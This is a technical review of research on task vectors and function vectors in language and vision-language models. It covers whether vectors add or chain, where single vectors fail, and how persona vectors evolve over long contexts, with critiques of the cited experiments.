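A model that can perform two steps separately often can't chain them. Llama 3 3B failed the combined task on 20 to 100% of the examples where it got every step right separately, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion parameters. The rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model that can write out intermediate steps before answering. Having vectors for both steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a model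 can perform the chain in a single pass.

For the chains that Llama 3 3B solved, the researchers applied the model's final linear map to the hidden state after each layer to see which words scored highly. When the task was to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym scored highly in the middle layers, and the Spanish word did so later. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never scored highly, although the model produced the right year.

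A second way of decoding the hidden states gave similar results, and so did an intervention on them, although a name that the first method can't find might still be present in some other form. In most individual examples, the signal for the intermediate result was either strong or nearly absent.

Whether the model showed an intermediate result depended partly on the geometry of its word vectors. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how well adding a single fixed offset to an input's vector predicted the output direction for its answer. The better the offset worked for a task, the weaker the sign of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65 across tasks). Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the model showed an intermediate result.

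Adding task vectors would chain tasks automatically only if each task adds a fixed offset to a word's vector. If one task adds d₁ and the next adds d₂, adding d₁ + d₂ performs both at once, without producing the intermediate word. No fixed offset can produce antonyms, so if a sum includes an antonym vector, later layers would have to compute the antonym first and then pass it to the next task.

No one seems to have combined the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could inject the sum of the capital and French vectors on the query "Poland" and look for "Warsaw" in the middle layers. If "Warsaw" appeared there before "Varsovie", and removing it prevented the correct answer, the sum would have made the model find the capital and then translate it. If "Warsaw" didn't appear, the two vectors might be acting as separate constraints on the answer.

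In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) also describe in-context learning as vector addition. But they predict an answer from the query and separator tokens within one task, so their results aren't evidence for or against adding vectors for different tasks.

### Adding subtasks in vision-language models

*On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models* (Shi, Wei and Inoue, 2026) tests plain sums of two vectors in models that read both images and text. Each subtask concerns an object's shape, color, material, size or position, and a combined task concerns two of these. In the paper's examples, an image with the text "cube" has the answer "yes", and an image with "red cube" has the answer "no". A combined task of this form involves checking whether two conditions both hold, rather than blending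 or chaining two tasks, so it should suit addition well.

The researchers extracted each vector from a prompt with three demonstrations and a dummy query, by copying the hidden state at the last text token. They summed the vectors for two subtasks and added the sum to the hidden state of a prompt with only a query. For comparison, they repeated this last step with a vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task.

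They used artificial images of simple objects (from the CLEVR dataset) and photographs (from GQA). The accuracies below are averages over the pairs of attributes, and the cosine similarity between the summed and the direct vector covers layers 17 to 24:

| Model | Images | Three demonstrations | Direct vector | Summed vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | Artificial | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74–0.83 |
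| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Artificial | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Artificial | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.85–0.90 |
| IDEFICS-8B | Photographs | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.83–0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Photographs | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Photographs | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.89–0.91 |

In IDEFICS, the summed vector works about as well as the direct one, and much better than the sum of vectors for two randomly chosen subtasks, which averaged 0.39 on artificial images. Sums of three vectors also worked on some tasks. The sum was more accurate than the direct vector for color, size and material together (0.96 versus 0.86), but less accurate for shape, color and position (0.52 versus 0.77).

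Results for the other two models show that a high cosine doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On artificial images, their summed vectors are closer in direction to their direct vectors than IDEFICS's are, but their accuracies are only about 0.2. LLaVA's cosines fall in nearly the same range for artificial images and photographs, but its accuracy is 0.20 on artificial images and 0.65 on photographs.

LLaVA's failure may have little to do with addition, because its direct vectors also score only 0.10 to 0.12 on three of the five artificial tasks. On the other two, they score 0.81 and 0.95 with no variation across three random seeds, which is what would happen if the model always gave the same answer. Qwen is a clearer counterexample because its direct vectors work on artificial images, outperforming the demonstrations on average, but its summed vectors fail on all five tasks.

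Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that task vectors in these models are additive. The evidence supports this for IDEFICS and for photographs, with some reservations even there. For shape and color in photographs, LLaVA's direct vector scored 0.65 when extracted from three demonstrations but 0.01 from two, and the summed vector's score dropped from 0.69 to 0.24. It is hard to generalize from results that change this much when one demonstration is removed.

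Their analysis of individual tokens is weaker evidence than it seems. In IDEFICS, the hidden states for a word such as "red" had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between prompts for one attribute and prompts for two, while the hidden states for different words had a similarity of about 0.3. We would expect the same word to have similar hidden states in similar prompts whether or not task vectors add up.

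### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Even when the tasks differ, whole hidden states share information such as the prompt format, which raises the cosine between any two of them. Suppose the first entry of a vector holds this common part and each of the other four stands for one attribute. Color and size then have these (invented) vectors:

color = (3, 1, 0, 0, 0), size = (3, 0, 1, 0, 0)

Let the direct vector for color and size together be (3, 1, 1, 0, 0). The separate vectors for color and size add up to (6, 1, 1, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the direct vector. The sum for two unrelated attributes, (6, 0, 0, 1, 1), contains nothing about color or size, but its cosine with the direct vector is still 0.88.

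For Qwen on artificial images, random sums had cosines of 0.76 to 0.80 with the direct vector, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for the correct sums, so most of the similarity is not specific to the subtasks. Subtracting the average vector over all tasks before computing the cosine would make it more informative.

Even then, a small difference in direction can have a large effect if the later layers are sensitive to it. A cosine of 0.9 leaves an angle of about 26 degrees, and 19% of the vector's squared length is perpendicular to the target, which could include the part that determines the answer. Cosine also ignores length, so it can't detect that a sum is much too large. Only an injection test shows whether the sum produces the behavior, and it must also test the direct vector and a random sum for comparison.

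### What can break a sum

When the directions of two vectors overlap, adding one changes the strength of the other. *ORBIT* (2026) measured this overlap for steering vectors, which change a model's style or personality rather than its in-context task. In one layer, the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46, while those for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45. If all four vectors have length 1, adding the casual and empathetic vectors raises the strength along each direction from 1 to 1.46, which exaggerates both tones. Adding the concise and expert vectors lowers the strength along each direction from 1 to 0.55, which weakens both tones.

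When two vectors differ in length, the longer one dominates the direction of their sum, even if they are perpendicular. If the capital vector is three times as long as the French vector, the sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the capital vector and 0.32 with the French vector. The model may then name the capital without translating it. Rescaling both vectors to the same length doesn't necessarily help, because a shorter vector may have a larger effect on the output. In *ORBIT*, the lengths of the trait vectors also varied between layers, and different traits dominated at different layers.

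Shi and colleagues' method also has a problem with the length of the summed vector. They add two whole hidden states to the query's own, so whatever the three have in common is included three times. Transformers rescale hidden states before each layer, so information about the query then makes up a smaller part of the later layers' input.

Later layers can also respond to a sum in a way that neither vector would produce alone. For example, each lookup unit in Yan and colleagues' proof corresponds to one task and one symbol. It adds its task's weight to 1 if its symbol is the current one and to 0 otherwise, subtracts 1, and is active if the result is positive. If an injected sum raises the weight of task A from 1 to 2, the unit for task A and symbol 6 gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 when the current symbol is not 6. Task A's units for all the other symbols become active too, so the model no longer distinguishes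 the current symbol properly. A sum can therefore fail because it is too long, even if its direction is exactly right.

However, function vectors depend on such nonlinear layers for much of their effect. Todd and colleagues measured which words the capitals vector made more likely in GPT-J. When the query was South Africa, the first token of "Pretoria" gained 4.7 in log-probability, while "London" and "Paris", which the vector promotes when decoded directly, gained only 1.3 and 1.0. The later layers had evidently combined the vector with the query. If the capital and French vectors are added, these layers must combine both with the query. To chain the tasks, they must also find the capital early enough for other layers to translate it.

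## When does a single task vector fail to carry the task?

Unlike most tasks in the previous section, some tasks have no single vector that works. The hidden state may hold too much of the context to split into a task part and a token part, or the task may be new to the model. The mapping may also be too complex for one vector, or the answer may have several parts that need different information.

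### Brackets that match at a distance

Yan and colleagues designed the bracket experiment as a counterexample to their own account. Each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, of which there are 16,796. A sequence starts out as random symbols from 0 to 5. At each position, with probability 0.25, the next bracket of the string replaces the random symbol. With the shorter string "(()())", a sequence could begin

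3 ( 0 5 2 1 ( 4 ) 0 )

The researchers trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on sequences of 192 tokens. Placing all 20 brackets takes about 80 tokens on average.

The most recent brackets don't always determine what can come next. The prefixes "((()()" and "(())()" end in the same three brackets, but a closing bracket can follow only the first. The researchers measured the share of the hidden states' variance at each bracket that the task and the last three brackets don't explain. This share rose to nearly 1 where a bracket had to match a distant partner and fell to almost zero elsewhere. It never exceeded 0.084 at the end of the context in the original dice, regression and Markov-chain models.

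The hidden state records the order of the brackets, not just the running count (opening brackets minus closing ones). The running count leaves 58 to 84% of the variance unexplained, while the full prefix, meaning all the brackets so far in order, leaves only about 3%.

These figures don't quite match the description of the first measurement. A string and a position in it determine the full prefix, so accounting for the exact string should leave at most about 3% unexplained. The values near 1 presumably come from comparing different strings that share their last three brackets.

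The context does have a short summary. If all 16,796 strings are equally likely, the chance that the next bracket is an opening one depends only on the running count and the number of brackets so far. In strings of six brackets, for example, the prefixes "(()" and "()(" have the same two possible endings, "())" and ")()". After seven of the 20 brackets, there are 35 possible prefixes but only four possible counts, yet the model's final hidden states still distinguish the prefixes. The model seems to keep details that it doesn't need for its predictions, so good predictions don't guarantee a compact hidden state.

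A task vector is also of little use for bracket strings because the model can identify the string only late in the sequence. With a die, a model can identify it after a few rolls and use that knowledge for every later prediction. But it can be certain of a bracket string only when one possible completion is left, and by then the count and the number of brackets are enough to complete it.

A single task vector can still carry the task when the next symbol depends on many earlier ones. If it depends on the last w symbols, the window of those w symbols can replace the current token, so that the hidden state is the sum of a task part and a window part. Yan and colleagues report that their account still holds for Markov chains with w up to 10, although it gradually gets less accurate. But the number of possible windows grows quickly with w. With two symbols, there are already 1,024 windows of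 length ten.

### Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

A weighted average of task vectors can represent uncertainty about which of those tasks applies, but it cannot represent a task that has no vector. Suppose a model has task vectors for three dice that show a six with probabilities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. If a fourth die shows a six half the time, no mixture of the first three gives a six a probability above 0.20, however many rolls the prompt contains.

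Yan and colleagues call this way of predicting task retrieval. The alternative, task learning, treats every possible die as a candidate. If all sets of face probabilities are equally likely at the outset, the best prediction after t rolls is

P(next roll is a) = (number of times a has come up + 1) / (t + 6)

With 47 sixes in 94 rolls, this gives 48/100, which is close to the fourth die's true probability. For Markov chains, the same formula applies to the symbols that have followed the current one. For regression, the best estimate of the weights is

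ŵ = (XᵀX + 0.25 I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs so far, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. A model that learns in this way needs to keep track of counts or similar statistics of the context, not a list of tasks from training.

### Why a few task vectors can't cover every new task

The centered vectors of three dice lie in a plane, but specifying a new die takes five numbers (the sixth probability follows from the other five). If a model has to distinguish dice that are half as far apart as before, there are about 2⁵ = 32 times as many dice to represent, but a plane fits only 2² = 4 times as many points at half the spacing. At some level of detail, the vectors of different dice must nearly coincide.

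Yan and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let k be the dimension of the task subspace, and let d₀ be the number of independent directions in which the correct prediction can change as the task changes. For a fixed current token, consider how far the average hidden states of tasks near some starting point lie from the task subspace (after shifting it by the token's vector). The bound is

largest distance ≥ (c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d₀/k) − 1)

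Here δ is the largest error in the model's predictions, and L limits how fast the predictions can change as the hidden state changes. C is the spread of the hidden states for these tasks, and c reflects how much the correct predictions differ between them. When d₀ is much larger than k, the last term is close to zero, so an accurate model must use directions outside the task subspace. If the decoder has a smaller L, the hidden states must be further apart, which increases the distance.

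The bound is weaker than it looks for the tasks in these experiments. For the predictions to differ as much as they should, the hidden states must be spread out enough that C is at least eight times (c − δ)/L. The bound is then positive only if d₀ is more than about 3.2 times k. For dice, d₀/k is only 5/2, so the formula gives no information. It gives none for Markov chains either, because a fixed current symbol also leaves five free probabilities. The full theorem could still give a positive bound by comparing at a finer spacing, but it doesn't apply to regression, where the outputs are continuous. The case for a separate subspace therefore rests mainly on measurements.

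### Removing one subspace or the other

To get models that can do both, Yan and colleagues trained transformers on three main tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rarer tasks, which shared the remaining 10%. They tested the models on new tasks and measured how much of the average hidden states on these tasks lay in the subspace spanned by the three main task vectors.

The overlap stays high when training includes few rarer tasks and falls close to zero when it includes many. A low overlap is weak evidence of separation by itself, because a plane contains on average only 2/128, or about 1.6%, of the squared length of a random vector in 128 dimensions. But in all three experiments the overlap starts high and drops only as the models get better at learning new tasks, so the separation develops during training.

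The researchers also tested whether the models need each subspace. To suppress the task subspace, they changed the hidden state in the middle layers to

new h = h − γPh

where P projects onto the subspace and γ sets the strength. For new tasks, they searched the directions perpendicular to the task subspace for a small set that mattered for the rarer tasks, using held-out data, and suppressed those instead.

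They report the increase in prediction loss as a percentage of what the model normally gains from the context, so 100% means that the whole gain is lost:

| Experiment | Task subspace removed: main tasks | Task subspace removed: new tasks | Perpendicular subspace removed: main tasks | Perpendicular subspace removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
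| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Damaging one subspace mainly affects the known tasks, and damaging the other mainly affects the new ones, which is a double dissociation. Damaging the same number of random perpendicular directions lowers performance by only 2 to 3%. The separation breaks down in the last layers, where the hidden state mostly encodes the next prediction, which both kinds of task need.

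Losses above 100% mean that the model predicts worse than it does without any context. This can happen when γ is greater than 1, as in the test on the perpendicular subspace. The three centered task vectors sum to zero, so subtracting twice the vector for die A leaves −θ(A), which equals θ(B) + θ(C). The model then has evidence for the wrong dice instead of no evidence. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that a subspace is "removed" when γ is greater than 1, though the contrast between known and new tasks is still clear.

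The researchers found the perpendicular subspace using the rarer training tasks, but it was also essential for tasks the model had never seen. The model apparently handles many of the rarer tasks as if they were new, by learning them from the context. Consistent with this, context statistics can be read from the perpendicular subspace with a linear map.

A new die could still have a task vector in the broader sense. Long sequences from that die may have a stable average hidden state (the theorem assumes they do), and a researcher could subtract the overall mean from that average and inject the result. The resulting vector wouldn't be a mixture of the vectors for known dice, so a small, fixed set of vectors isn't enough for new tasks.

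### What makes a model switch

Yan and colleagues compared each model's predictions with ideal retrieval and ideal learning. The predictions were closer to retrieval early in training and with few rarer tasks, and moved closer to learning with more training and more of these tasks. The switch came earlier in training as the number of rarer tasks increased.

A larger number of tasks could cause the switch in two ways. The model might run out of capacity to store them, or it might be trained on too few sequences of each to memorize it. The rarer tasks always share 10% of the data, so adding more of them leaves fewer sequences for each. A standard run for dice or Markov chains has 30,000 steps of 128 sequences, so a single rarer task would appear in about 384,000 sequences, but each of 1,024 rarer tasks would appear in only about 375.

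When the researchers kept the amount of data per rarer task constant, the switch disappeared within the range they could test. Widening the hidden states from 32 to 512 numbers only delayed it. They conclude that data per task, not model capacity, drives the switch.

Longer training also delayed the switch, which seems to conflict with the finding that models move toward learning as training goes on. Both could be true if models first become better at learning from context and then, given enough repetitions, memorize the rarer tasks. This would fit the earlier work that Yan and colleagues cite, in which general solutions appeared during training and later gave way to others. Whether a small transformer has a vector for a given task can therefore depend on when training stops.

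### A task vector as a single demonstration

A model that can do a task well may still be unable to do it from a single vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a linear combination of the original ones. For the antonym prompt, the vector would act like one blended pair, partly "hot → cold" and partly "big → small". The previous sections gave evidence that demonstrations roughly sum to a vector, and the conjecture adds that later layers use this sum as they would a single demonstration.

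The theoretical argument concerns linear transformers, in which attention weights are not normalized with a softmax. The task is to infer a matrix W from pairs x and y = Wx. Each demonstration takes up three tokens, with an empty one between x and y to play the part of the arrow. Dong and colleagues show that the training loss has stationary points with a particular division of labor:

1. The first layer combines each x with its y. At each arrow, it also forms a weighted sum of all the x's and, with the same weights, of all the y's.
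2. The later layers use the combined pairs to estimate W by a version of gradient descent and apply the estimate to the query.

Training could stop at a stationary point, but it won't necessarily do so. However, the weights of the trained models did have the predicted structure. In small models with four-dimensional inputs, injecting the sum from the last arrow also worked about as well as giving one demonstration.

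In the simplest case, gradient descent estimates W, up to a constant, as

W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

With only a task vector, the model has one blended input, x̄, and one blended output, ȳ, so the estimate is W′ = ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of ȳ.

Switching the case of a letter shows why this can be a problem. Let (1, 0) stand for "a" and (0, 1) for "A", and suppose that the demonstrations are "a → A" and "A → a". Keeping the demonstrations separate gives

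W′ = [0 1; 1 0]

(the semicolon separates the rows). This matrix swaps the two letters correctly. Averaging the demonstrations gives a blended input and a blended output that are both (½, ½), so

W′ = [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]

This turns both letters into (¼, ¼), which favors neither case. If the blend weights "a → A" by ¾ and "A → a" by ¼, the output for both letters is a multiple of (¼, ¾), so the model would always answer "A" and be right half the time.

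Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x, because both outputs are multiples of the same vector. They therefore predict that task vectors fail on most tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse, but work for copying and perhaps for antonyms, which they treat as y = −x.

### Reversible mappings in language models

They tested this on the pretrained model LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations, or about 60 tokens if each word and symbol is one token. The task vector is a copied hidden state, as in Hendel and colleagues' method. These are some of the accuracies:

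| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, other direction | Demonstrations, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense and gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
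| Present and past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Copying letters | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Switching between lower and upper case is the clearest failure. The vector works for each direction separately, and demonstrations work for both directions together, but the vector's accuracy drops to 55% when it has to cover both. With the vector, the model can find the right letter but fails to distinguish between upper and lower case. The results for French and the past tense are weaker evidence about task vectors because the model also does badly with demonstrations.

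The results match the prediction, but the rank argument rules out too much. A rank-one matrix also can't map "a" to "A" and "b" to "B" unless the vectors for "A" and "B" are parallel. The two exceptions in the proof apply to one pair at a time, so copying a whole alphabet or finding antonyms for many unrelated adjectives should fail too. Yet the vectors reached 0.91 for capitalizing letters, 0.98 for copying and 0.73 for antonyms. A pretrained model's weights probably already encode these mappings, so the model doesn't have to build them from the vector alone. Dong and colleagues' injection test in linear transformers doesn't address this problem, because it uses only tasks where W has rank one.

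Another explanation, which covers both the failures and the exceptions, is that demonstrations in both directions may produce a blend of two task vectors, "to upper case" and "to lower case", without the rule for choosing between them. The model would then produce the right letter but not reliably in the right case. Copying and antonyms would avoid this problem because they are the same task in both directions. Training a single vector on case switching would help decide between the explanations. If the trained vector worked, it would show that a single vector can carry the task and that the limit lies in what the copied state contains.

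Comparing a task vector with a single demonstration also gives mixed results. In LLaMA 13B, a vector from a ten-shot prompt was about as accurate as one ordinary demonstration on factual knowledge (69% and 70%), but it scored much higher on grammar (85% and 56%) and translation (74% and 58%). Choosing the best layer for the vector may explain part of this lead, but 29 points is a large gap. If a task vector acts as one demonstration, it is a much better one than the average pair in a prompt. In the version of their paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call task vectors "representative demonstrations" distilled from the original ones, which fits this result better.

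Ordinary runs also provide some evidence. Dong and colleagues multiplied attention weights by their effect on the loss to estimate which connections matter. In one layer, just before the one where injection worked best, the last arrow drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations. Changing one demonstration at a time altered the task vector more when the demonstration came late in the prompt. Their theory predicts this pattern if earlier tokens can't attend to later ones and training randomly drops tokens.

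Without such random losses, task vectors did not help the linear transformers, which performed equally well with and without the extra arrow tokens. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret the vectors as backup copies of information already in the demonstrations. This could help explain why ordinary training sometimes produces weak task vectors or none.

### Injecting several vectors

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several different vectors should raise the rank of the estimate. In the case-switching example, one vector might weight the demonstrations ¾ and ¼, and another ¼ and ¾. Adding their two estimates gives

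W′ = [⅜ ⅝; ⅝ ⅜]

which favors the correct case for both letters. In a linear transformer, then, two suitable vectors can perform a task that one can't.

Dong and colleagues tried this in language models by replacing the hidden state at every arrow of a few-shot prompt, each with a vector from a different ten-shot prompt. The following accuracies are for LLaMA 13B, averaged over nine reversible tasks, most of which appear in the table above:

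| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

Using vectors at all arrows outperforms using a single vector in every row, but by only one to two percentage points, which is about as much as repeated runs vary. The gains on these tasks were below one point in the pretrained model Pythia 12B. Most of the improvement over the plain prompt comes from the vector at the last arrow.

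Such a small effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that each vector works as an additional demonstration. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the order of attention. In their theory, every arrow can draw on the whole prompt and contributes equally. In these language models, only the last arrow can attend to the whole prompt, and the conflicting-task test by Hendel and colleagues suggests that the model relies mainly on that position to decide which task to perform. The model may therefore make little use of the vectors at the other arrows.

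Making the vector depend on the query is a more direct remedy for case switching, because the vector can then indicate which way to switch each letter. But like the adaptive vectors discussed earlier, a query-dependent vector can also carry part of the answer.

### Tasks with several parts

Most of the tasks so far have an answer of one word or one letter, so one vector before the answer could in principle be enough. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested task vectors in the pretrained model Llama 3 8B on a much wider range of tasks. They built a dataset of 3,096 tasks, each with 30 input-output pairs, from Alpaca, a collection of written instructions with answers.

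As in the smaller studies, injection worked best in the middle of the model, around layer 15. Its effectiveness varied considerably by task type. For complex tasks, Tikhonov and colleagues found that the model relies on several vectors, each specific to a subtask, instead of one vector for the whole task. They interpret this as evidence that the model's knowledge of a task is distributed.

Suppose each demonstration gives a country's capital and then its currency, as in "Japan → Tokyo, yen". The model has to predict the capital at the arrow, but it doesn't have to predict the currency until the comma. It could therefore form a task vector for the capital at the arrow and another for the currency at the comma. A researcher who copies only the hidden state at the arrow would then get "Warsaw" for "Poland" but might not get "zloty".

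For a task like this, injecting more vectors at the arrow wouldn't necessarily help. The researcher would have to inject the currency vector at the comma, where the model normally uses it. Unlike injecting several vectors for the same task at all the arrows, this requires knowing where one subtask ends and the next begins. That is easy when a comma separates them but much harder in a free-form answer, where different correct answers can have their parts in different places.

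A task that needs several copied vectors might still work with a single vector obtained another way. Hidden states in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, which leaves plenty of room for both a capital part and a currency part. The model may not store both at the arrow because it can get the second from the demonstrations later. When the copied vector is injected into a prompt that contains only a query, there are no demonstrations to supply the second part. A vector trained on complete answers might hold both parts.

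The dataset also has only 30 pairs per task, so a low score on one task is not good evidence that it needs more than one vector. Some of the pairs have to serve as demonstrations, and even if all 30 were available for testing, an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Comparisons between large groups of tasks can still be precise.

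## Does the additive account hold in pretrained models and longer prompts?

The best evidence that a hidden state separates into a task part and a token part comes from small transformers with contexts of at most 192 tokens. Yan and colleagues also looked for task vectors in pretrained models, with up to 128 statements in the context, and found hidden states that approach the right vector as the context grows. But they didn't repeat their variance test on these models, so we still don't know how large the interaction between task and token is in them. Two other groups report additive behavior in pretrained models, but the parts that add up are context and steering in one case, and names and roles in the other.

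### Word tasks in twelve models

Yan and colleagues took 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as translating into French and finding antonyms, and ran them on 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt has 20 demonstrations in the form "hot: cold", or about 80 tokens if each word and symbol is one token. To get each task's vector, they averaged the hidden state at the colon after the query over 100 prompts. They then fitted a combination of the 12 vectors to the hidden states from 60 new prompts per task.

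For comparison, they paired each task with an unnatural variant that a model is unlikely to have met in training. The answer to "table" might be "t", the answer to "run" might be "runrun", or the usual answer might appear spelled backwards. They also included ordinary prose that demonstrates no task. These are the R² values for some of the models, in the layer where the fit to the familiar tasks is best, with the median accuracy on those tasks:

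| Model | R², familiar tasks | R², unnatural tasks | R², prose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.67 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

(A negative value means that the combination fits worse than the average over all prompts.)

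In every model except Gemma 3 4B, the task vectors account for 51 to 67% of the variation on familiar tasks and at most 12% on unnatural ones. The fit to familiar tasks peaks between 41 and 71% of the way through the model. The injection experiments also worked best in middle layers.

The low values for unnatural tasks are less informative, because prose scores about as low. Twelve centered vectors span at most 11 of the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state, so we would expect the hidden states of almost any unrelated text to lie mostly outside that span. The result shows that these models don't represent an unnatural task as a mixture of the 12 familiar ones, but it doesn't show that they have a separate subspace for learning new tasks.

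Gemma 3 4B is the exception because its hidden states share a large component whatever the text, so even prose reaches an R² of 0.38. Unnatural tasks score only 0.04 higher than prose, a gain similar to that in the other models, so part of the exception may come from the measure. But the projections of hidden states for unnatural tasks onto three of the task vectors also vary more in this model than in the others, and Yan and colleagues offer no explanation.

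Llama 3 8B's median accuracy of 8% with 20 demonstrations is also puzzling, because it is far below what Hendel and colleagues found for older LLaMA models on similar tasks. The scoring may have missed correct answers. If the figure is right, the model's hidden states distinguish tasks that it mostly can't perform. Either way, a good fit to the task vectors isn't evidence that the model uses them.

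### How much of the convergence is automatic

To see how quickly the models identify a task, Yan and colleagues fitted the hidden states with the vectors for five of the tasks and checked whether the correct task's vector had the largest weight. After one demonstration, it did only 18 to 32% of the time, about what guessing would give. After four demonstrations, it did at least 97% of the time in every model, and after 20 it always did. By then, the average weight on the correct task was 0.94 to 0.96.

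That last figure is weaker evidence for the additive account than it seems, because the task vectors are themselves averages of hidden states after 20 demonstrations. If new prompts of the same kind have the same average hidden state, their average weight on the right task must be 1, apart from sampling error. This would be true even if the hidden states contained a large interaction between task and query.

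The speed of the change is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee that the right vector ranks first after four demonstrations. Surprisingly, one demonstration isn't enough, even though "dog: chien" already identifies the task as translation into French. Perhaps the models represent a task differently after one example than after 20, so vectors from the longer prompts don't capture the one-example representation.

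The experiment also can't test the separation claim, because every hidden state is taken at a colon, so the current token never changes. The query does change, but the researchers don't measure how it interacts with the task.

They explain that a direct test would need reliable estimates of the interaction over a large set of real tokens. A smaller test seems feasible, though, because many of the word tasks accept the same queries. Researchers could run "hot" and "small" through both the antonym and the French prompts and check whether

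h(antonym, hot) − h(French, hot) ≈ h(antonym, small) − h(French, small)

Each h would be an average over prompts with different demonstrations. The equation should fail in the last layers, where the model has to prepare four different answers. If it held in the middle layers, that would be much better evidence for additive task vectors than a high weight on the right task.

Choosing the layer with the best fit doesn't fill this gap. In the small transformers, Yan and colleagues could check their choice against the interaction and against interventions, yet the layers they chose still included a Markov layer with a large interaction. They have neither check in the pretrained models, and they describe the evidence from those models as observational.

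### Personas over 128 statements

The experiments with the longest contexts study personas. A persona is the character that a model attributes to the speaker of a text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's answers change as its context provides more evidence of a persona. Yan and colleagues used the collection of statements from that paper to look for a corresponding change in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

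Their prompts list statements such as "I have what it takes to get to the top" and end with "Another statement about myself:". Each persona vector is an average over three contexts of 128 statements. With about 12 tokens per statement, such a context has around 1,500 tokens. The researchers then fitted the hidden states from new contexts of different lengths with the vectors for three personas: psychopathy, an interest in science, and agreeableness. For contexts of psychopathy statements, they found:

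| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| R² | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The other two personas gave similar results, and so did Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the setup nearly determines the values at both ends of the curve. With no statements, the three contexts are identical, so each persona gets a weight of one third. At 128 statements, the new contexts are as long as those used to build the vectors, so the average weight should be close to 1.

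The measured weights between these endpoints don't look much like an ideal observer's posterior. If each statement were only twice as likely to come from the right persona as from either of the others, the posterior would be 0.89 after four statements and above 0.9999 after 16. The measured weights are 0.50 and 0.60, respectively. A model may discount repeated evidence, so Yan and colleagues are right to call their result qualitative.

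The hidden state also shows little sign of having settled by 128 statements. The weight rises by 0.13 between 16 and 64 statements and by 0.22 between 64 and 128, and R² more than doubles over that last step. This could happen if the persona vectors partly encode features specific to 128-statement contexts. Testing contexts of 256 statements would be a simple check, because the weight should stay near 1 if the vectors are the long-context limits that the theory requires.

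The researchers also mixed psychopathy and science statements in contexts of 32 statements. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathy statements, with a correlation of 0.985. They take this as the counterpart of intermediate beliefs in the small transformers. But as with prompts that mix several tasks, a weight that follows the proportions looks more like an average of the statements than a posterior. Wang and colleagues found similar averaging for demonstrations.

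Such an average might not even represent a persona, since the vectors may partly encode the topic. Statements about science use different words from statements about getting ahead, and the researchers chose these three personas because they were the easiest to separate of the five they measured. The separation was also clearest very early in the models, in layer 6 of Llama and layer 1 of Qwen, though it was still strong in layer 12 of both.

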